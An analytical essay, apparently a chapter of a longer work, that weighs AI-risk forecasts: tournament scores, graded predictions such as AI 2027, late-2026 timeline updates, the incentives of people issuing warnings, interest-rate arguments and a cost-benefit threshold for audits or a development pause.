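In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have answers so far. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. Accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with how dangerous participants thought AI or the other threats were, so a reader can't use these scores to decide whose fears to believe.

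On AI itself, however, the two groups did differ. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

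The specialists were also more worried than the superforecasters. In the original tournament, the specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters.

Each of the four results favours the specialists by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying them gives about 65 to 1, but that is valid only if the results are independent. All four depended on how quickly language models improved, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one result.

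Another, less flattering explanation for the specialists' lead on AI is that people tend to expect fast progress in their own field. The same optimism made specialists less accurate than superforecasters on hydrogen. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend. All four AI questions were about AI's abilities, so even a perfect score on them would be weak evidence about whether AI will do harm.

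### Forecasts that came too early and too late

Critics of AI warnings often point to predictions that failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September and marked four as misses, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site picks "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than most. Its grades also involve judgement. It counts Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss, though one coding agent was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025.

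Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that AI might match people's general abilities by 2030, reached nearly the opposite verdict. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. Someone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

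| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton in 2016: AI will outdo radiologists within five years | Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021 | Too early |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on a software engineering benchmark by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too early |
| Survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in 2024: AI solves a major open mathematics problem around 2054 | September 2026 | Too late |
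| Todd in 2025: 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too late |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too late |

The errors depend on the period measured. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) reported that the very fast progress he had thought plausible for the first part of 2025 had not happened. Todd's 18-month period ends after a run of striking results in mathematics. Someone who always predicts fast progress will look good over a period like that, just as habitual alarmists looked good in March 2020. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the wider economy.

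A complete record of forecasts is more useful than any selection because it lets readers examine the failures. State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded all 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. These totals don't show how hard the predictions were, since anyone can reach 100% by predicting the obvious.

### How *AI 2027* has held up

The most detailed dated warning is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). It describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and has two endings, one of which goes badly for humanity. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. This matters for scoring, because a forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely year and still think the event probably won't happen then.

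AI Futures Project, run by the people who wrote the AI 2027 scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. Benchmark scores were lower than predicted, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher, at about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, but the organisation thought 65% was fairer because nearly half of those predictions were about computing power.

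By August, AI Futures Project had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from the choice of questions, because the group had dropped the benchmark predictions from mid-2025, which included a bad miss. The group also listed failures, including that China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described and that the public was paying less attention to AI than predicted, at least according to the survey the group had chosen.

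They deserve credit for publishing all this, though an outside grader would be better. The grading also covers only the start of the scenario. AI industry growth at 80% of the predicted pace can't show whether the bad ending, the good one or neither will follow, much as China's case counts in January 2020 couldn't show what would happen in Italy.

Other long-range warnings have had similar results so far. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 essay. It marks the essay's claim that freely available models would fall far behind as wrong, but the main predictions have not yet been settled.

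### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before led several forecasters to change their minds within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that everyone on the AI Futures Project's forecasting team now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. In August, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The team also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

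Nine days later, Croxton (2026) reported in the Defense One article *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

The AI Futures Project used several methods, but they were not independent. The team named METR's report as its biggest source, and several of the methods also extended trends in Anthropic's data, such as employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. The methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but if Anthropic's data are misleading, most of those dates are wrong.

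The team's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one it inferred from METR's report. The team concluded that the model's forecast was too slow. A sensible reader would partly accept that but also wonder whether METR's estimate is too high, especially since outsiders can't see most of the evidence.

The team has also revised its forecasts substantially in both directions. Its timelines lengthened during 2025. Then AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Drastic revisions were a bad sign in forecasting tournaments, but they can be right after major news, such as China's lockdown of Wuhan.

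Other forecasters who had read the same report were more cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the baseline. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

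A 20% chance is not reassuring, and both men agreed that the world needs a plan. They also made predictions that people can soon check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" even sooner, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance but credited the company for committing to a date.

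### What people gain from warning or reassuring

AI companies can profit from alarming claims, because a system that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. The Economist, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that some of the grandest claims come "with at least one eye on marketing". The companies also gain from sounding calm when regulators are listening. Because a developer can have a motive to sound either alarmed or calm, one has to ask who the audience was and which kind of statement would have pleased it.

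Campaigners need donations and attention. A forecasting group such as Sentinel, which scans millions of news items a week for signs of large-scale catastrophes, has more to do if catastrophes are likely. The AI Futures Project's reputation is tied to the year in the title of its best-known work, *AI 2027*, but its interests are mixed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one member of the team works for an investment firm that bought an early stake in Anthropic. Fast progress would presumably raise the value of that stake, but the pause the team now advocates could lower it.

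Sceptics also have reputations to protect, and someone known for criticising hype can lose standing by conceding that it was right in a particular case. Todd recalls that when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". People who change sides can also have a financial interest in doing so. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew his year-old view that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and disclosed that he now works with a company that sells AI forecasts. His reason is still easy to check, since AI agents held five of the top ten places in a public forecasting contest that August.

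Some people have made sacrifices to warn about AI. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after it was reported by Kelsey Piper, the journalist who had told Vox's readers to prepare for COVID. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers, though he was 75, which made leaving less of a sacrifice.

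Signing a statement requires much less sacrifice. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed one calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, and their companies went on building more capable models. Their signatures alone are weak evidence that they were sincere, though they may have been, since someone can think a technology dangerous and still believe it is safer in their own hands.

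Political spending mostly shows what the spenders want. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that launched with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Their spending suggests that they expected such rules to hurt them or the industry, but it is weak evidence about whether AI is safe.

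People who risk or give up something for a claim show that they believe it, but they can still be wrong. Balaji Srinivasan lost his bet, and Hinton misjudged the radiologists, though his resignation is good evidence of his sincerity. Admissions that embarrass the speaker are probably more useful. The AI Futures Project had nothing to gain from revealing that its model had given a 4% probability to what it now believed, and Todd volunteered that he had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027.

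### What interest rates imply

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in their January 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH* that if transformative AI were close, one might expect investors to have noticed. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis.

They looked at real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. People who expect AI to kill them have little reason to save either. Both hopes and fears about AI should therefore raise rates. A standard formula puts the real rate at

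*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

where *ρ* is how impatient people are, *g* is the growth they expect in consumption, and *σ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If *σ* is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% a year adds 28 percentage points. Real rates on ten-year US government bonds were between 1% and 2% when the essay appeared and still around 2% in late 2025.

Option traders were weeks behind the most worried specialists in February 2020, and investors could be making the same mistake about AI. But the traders' mistake lasted only weeks, and investors have been thinking hard about AI for years. A mistake about the distant future is harder to bet against, however. A trader who expected rates to rise in 2023 might have had to pay for the position for years, and money won on human extinction is worthless unless other investors become frightened before it happens.

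Even if bond investors are right, the argument does little to rule out a small chance that AI will soon transform the world. Suppose they give a 10% chance that within ten years AI will either kill them or make them so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters. A ten-year bond is then worth about 10% less to them, which raises its yield by only about one percentage point. A 50% chance would raise it by about seven. Rates near 2% are therefore hard to reconcile with investors thinking such a transformation is likely, but a 10% chance could easily go unnoticed in them, just as a similar chance of a severe pandemic could have gone unnoticed in share prices in February 2020.

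Rising interest rates would be ambiguous too, because companies borrowing to build data centres can push them up without anyone expecting an upheaval. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion between April and October 2025, which suggests that investors expected large profits from AI, but they could have expected the same of any very successful software business without expecting an upheaval.

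### Whether being right about COVID should count

Some of the people who now warn about AI also warned early about the virus, and their admirers treat the virus warnings as a reason to believe the AI warnings. This argument has some merit, because both cases required people to take a trend seriously while its effects were still small, and to risk looking foolish. A person who did that once has shown a willingness that many better-informed people lacked.

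Superforecasters also underestimated both the spread of the virus outside China and the progress of AI. Perhaps forecasters who do well on ordinary questions tend to underestimate rapid growth. Two cases are weak evidence of a general pattern, but they give some reason to discount superforecasters' calm when growth could be rapid.

The first argument against is that one correct call proves little. In the earlier worked example, a discerning person was only six times as likely as a guesser to have a perfect record on six outbreaks. If one commentator in 20 is discerning and the rest are guessing, a perfect record raises the chance that a commentator is discerning from 5% to about 24%. That record is also evidence only of skill at judging outbreaks, and knowing how a virus spreads doesn't help anyone predict whether an AI will obey its developers.

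People credited with foresight about COVID disagree about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, who both appear on Scott Aaronson's list, have argued publicly since 2008 about whether AI could suddenly outstrip humanity, and Yudkowsky is far more worried. Andreessen Horowitz banned handshakes in early February 2020 and later funded the campaign against strict AI rules. Anyone who wants to defer to the people who were right about COVID therefore needs some other basis for choosing among them.

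Others have a weaker COVID record than their reputation suggests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, did not tell his readers to prepare until early March 2020, and he scored below zero on his predictions that April.

All this suggests that someone's early COVID warning is a good reason to hear their argument about AI, but not to adopt their probability estimate. Most of these people have made claims about AI that have since proved true or false, and those claims are better evidence of their judgment about AI.

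### The action threshold for AI

The action threshold is a precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. It is hard to calculate for AI because nobody knows either number well. The numbers below are illustrative, chosen to show which assumptions matter.

Suppose that requiring developers to report incidents and admit outside auditors costs $1 billion, and that pausing the development of more advanced models for a year costs $1 trillion in delayed benefits. The harm from AI could be a disaster on the scale of a severe pandemic ($5 trillion), a collapse that costs the world about a year's output ($100 trillion), or human extinction ($8,000 trillion, valuing eight billion lives at $1 million each).

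| Response | Loss if disaster comes | Share prevented | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and audits | $5 trillion | 1% | 2% |
| Reporting and audits | $5 trillion | 0.1% | 20% |
| One-year pause | $5 trillion | 10% | Not worthwhile at any odds |
| One-year pause | $100 trillion | 10% | 10% |
| One-year pause | $100 trillion | 1% | 100% |
| One-year pause | $8,000 trillion | 1% | 1.25% |

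For reporting and audits, the answer depends mostly on whether they work, which requires an auditor to find the problem and someone to act on the finding. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn things left out of the public version of a company's report, but that the company can redact much of what they learn. If audits turn out to be useless, a government can drop them with little lost, unless the rules have driven out small developers or created false confidence.

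The case for a pause depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome could be. On these figures, someone who thinks AI could at worst cause a disaster like COVID should reject a pause even if they are certain the disaster is coming. Someone who thinks AI could cause extinction could support a pause if they put the chance of extinction only a little above 1%. Two people who agree about the pace of progress can therefore still disagree about a pause.

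The share prevented is just as important and harder to estimate. A pause that only postpones the danger by a year prevents almost nothing. To prevent more, a pause has to give researchers time to make AI safer, or governments time to agree on rules, and those gains have to last after development resumes. If only the more careful companies stop, less careful ones may catch up, and the share prevented could be negative, in which case no probability of disaster would justify the pause.

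The $1 trillion is also a guess. If AI is about to speed up medical research, a year's pause would mean more deaths as well as lost money. The pause would do less damage if slow institutions would have delayed most of the benefits anyway, as Kapoor and colleagues expect, though some of the feared harms may then be further off too.

Timing complicates the comparison with 2020. A government could order a lockdown within days, which was a reason to wait for better evidence. Stopping AI development everywhere could take years, because rival companies and countries would have to agree. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, waiting for certainty would leave too little time to reach that agreement. But if Erdil's median of 2040 is closer, a pause now would use up the world's willingness to accept one long before it is most needed.

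The probability of extinction is the least settled number. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Specialists' estimates are less erratic, but the tournament scores give no basis for choosing between a specialist's 3% and a superforecaster's 0.38%. If extinction is valued as in the table and a pause would prevent 1% of the risk, a pause is justified at 3% but not at 0.38%.
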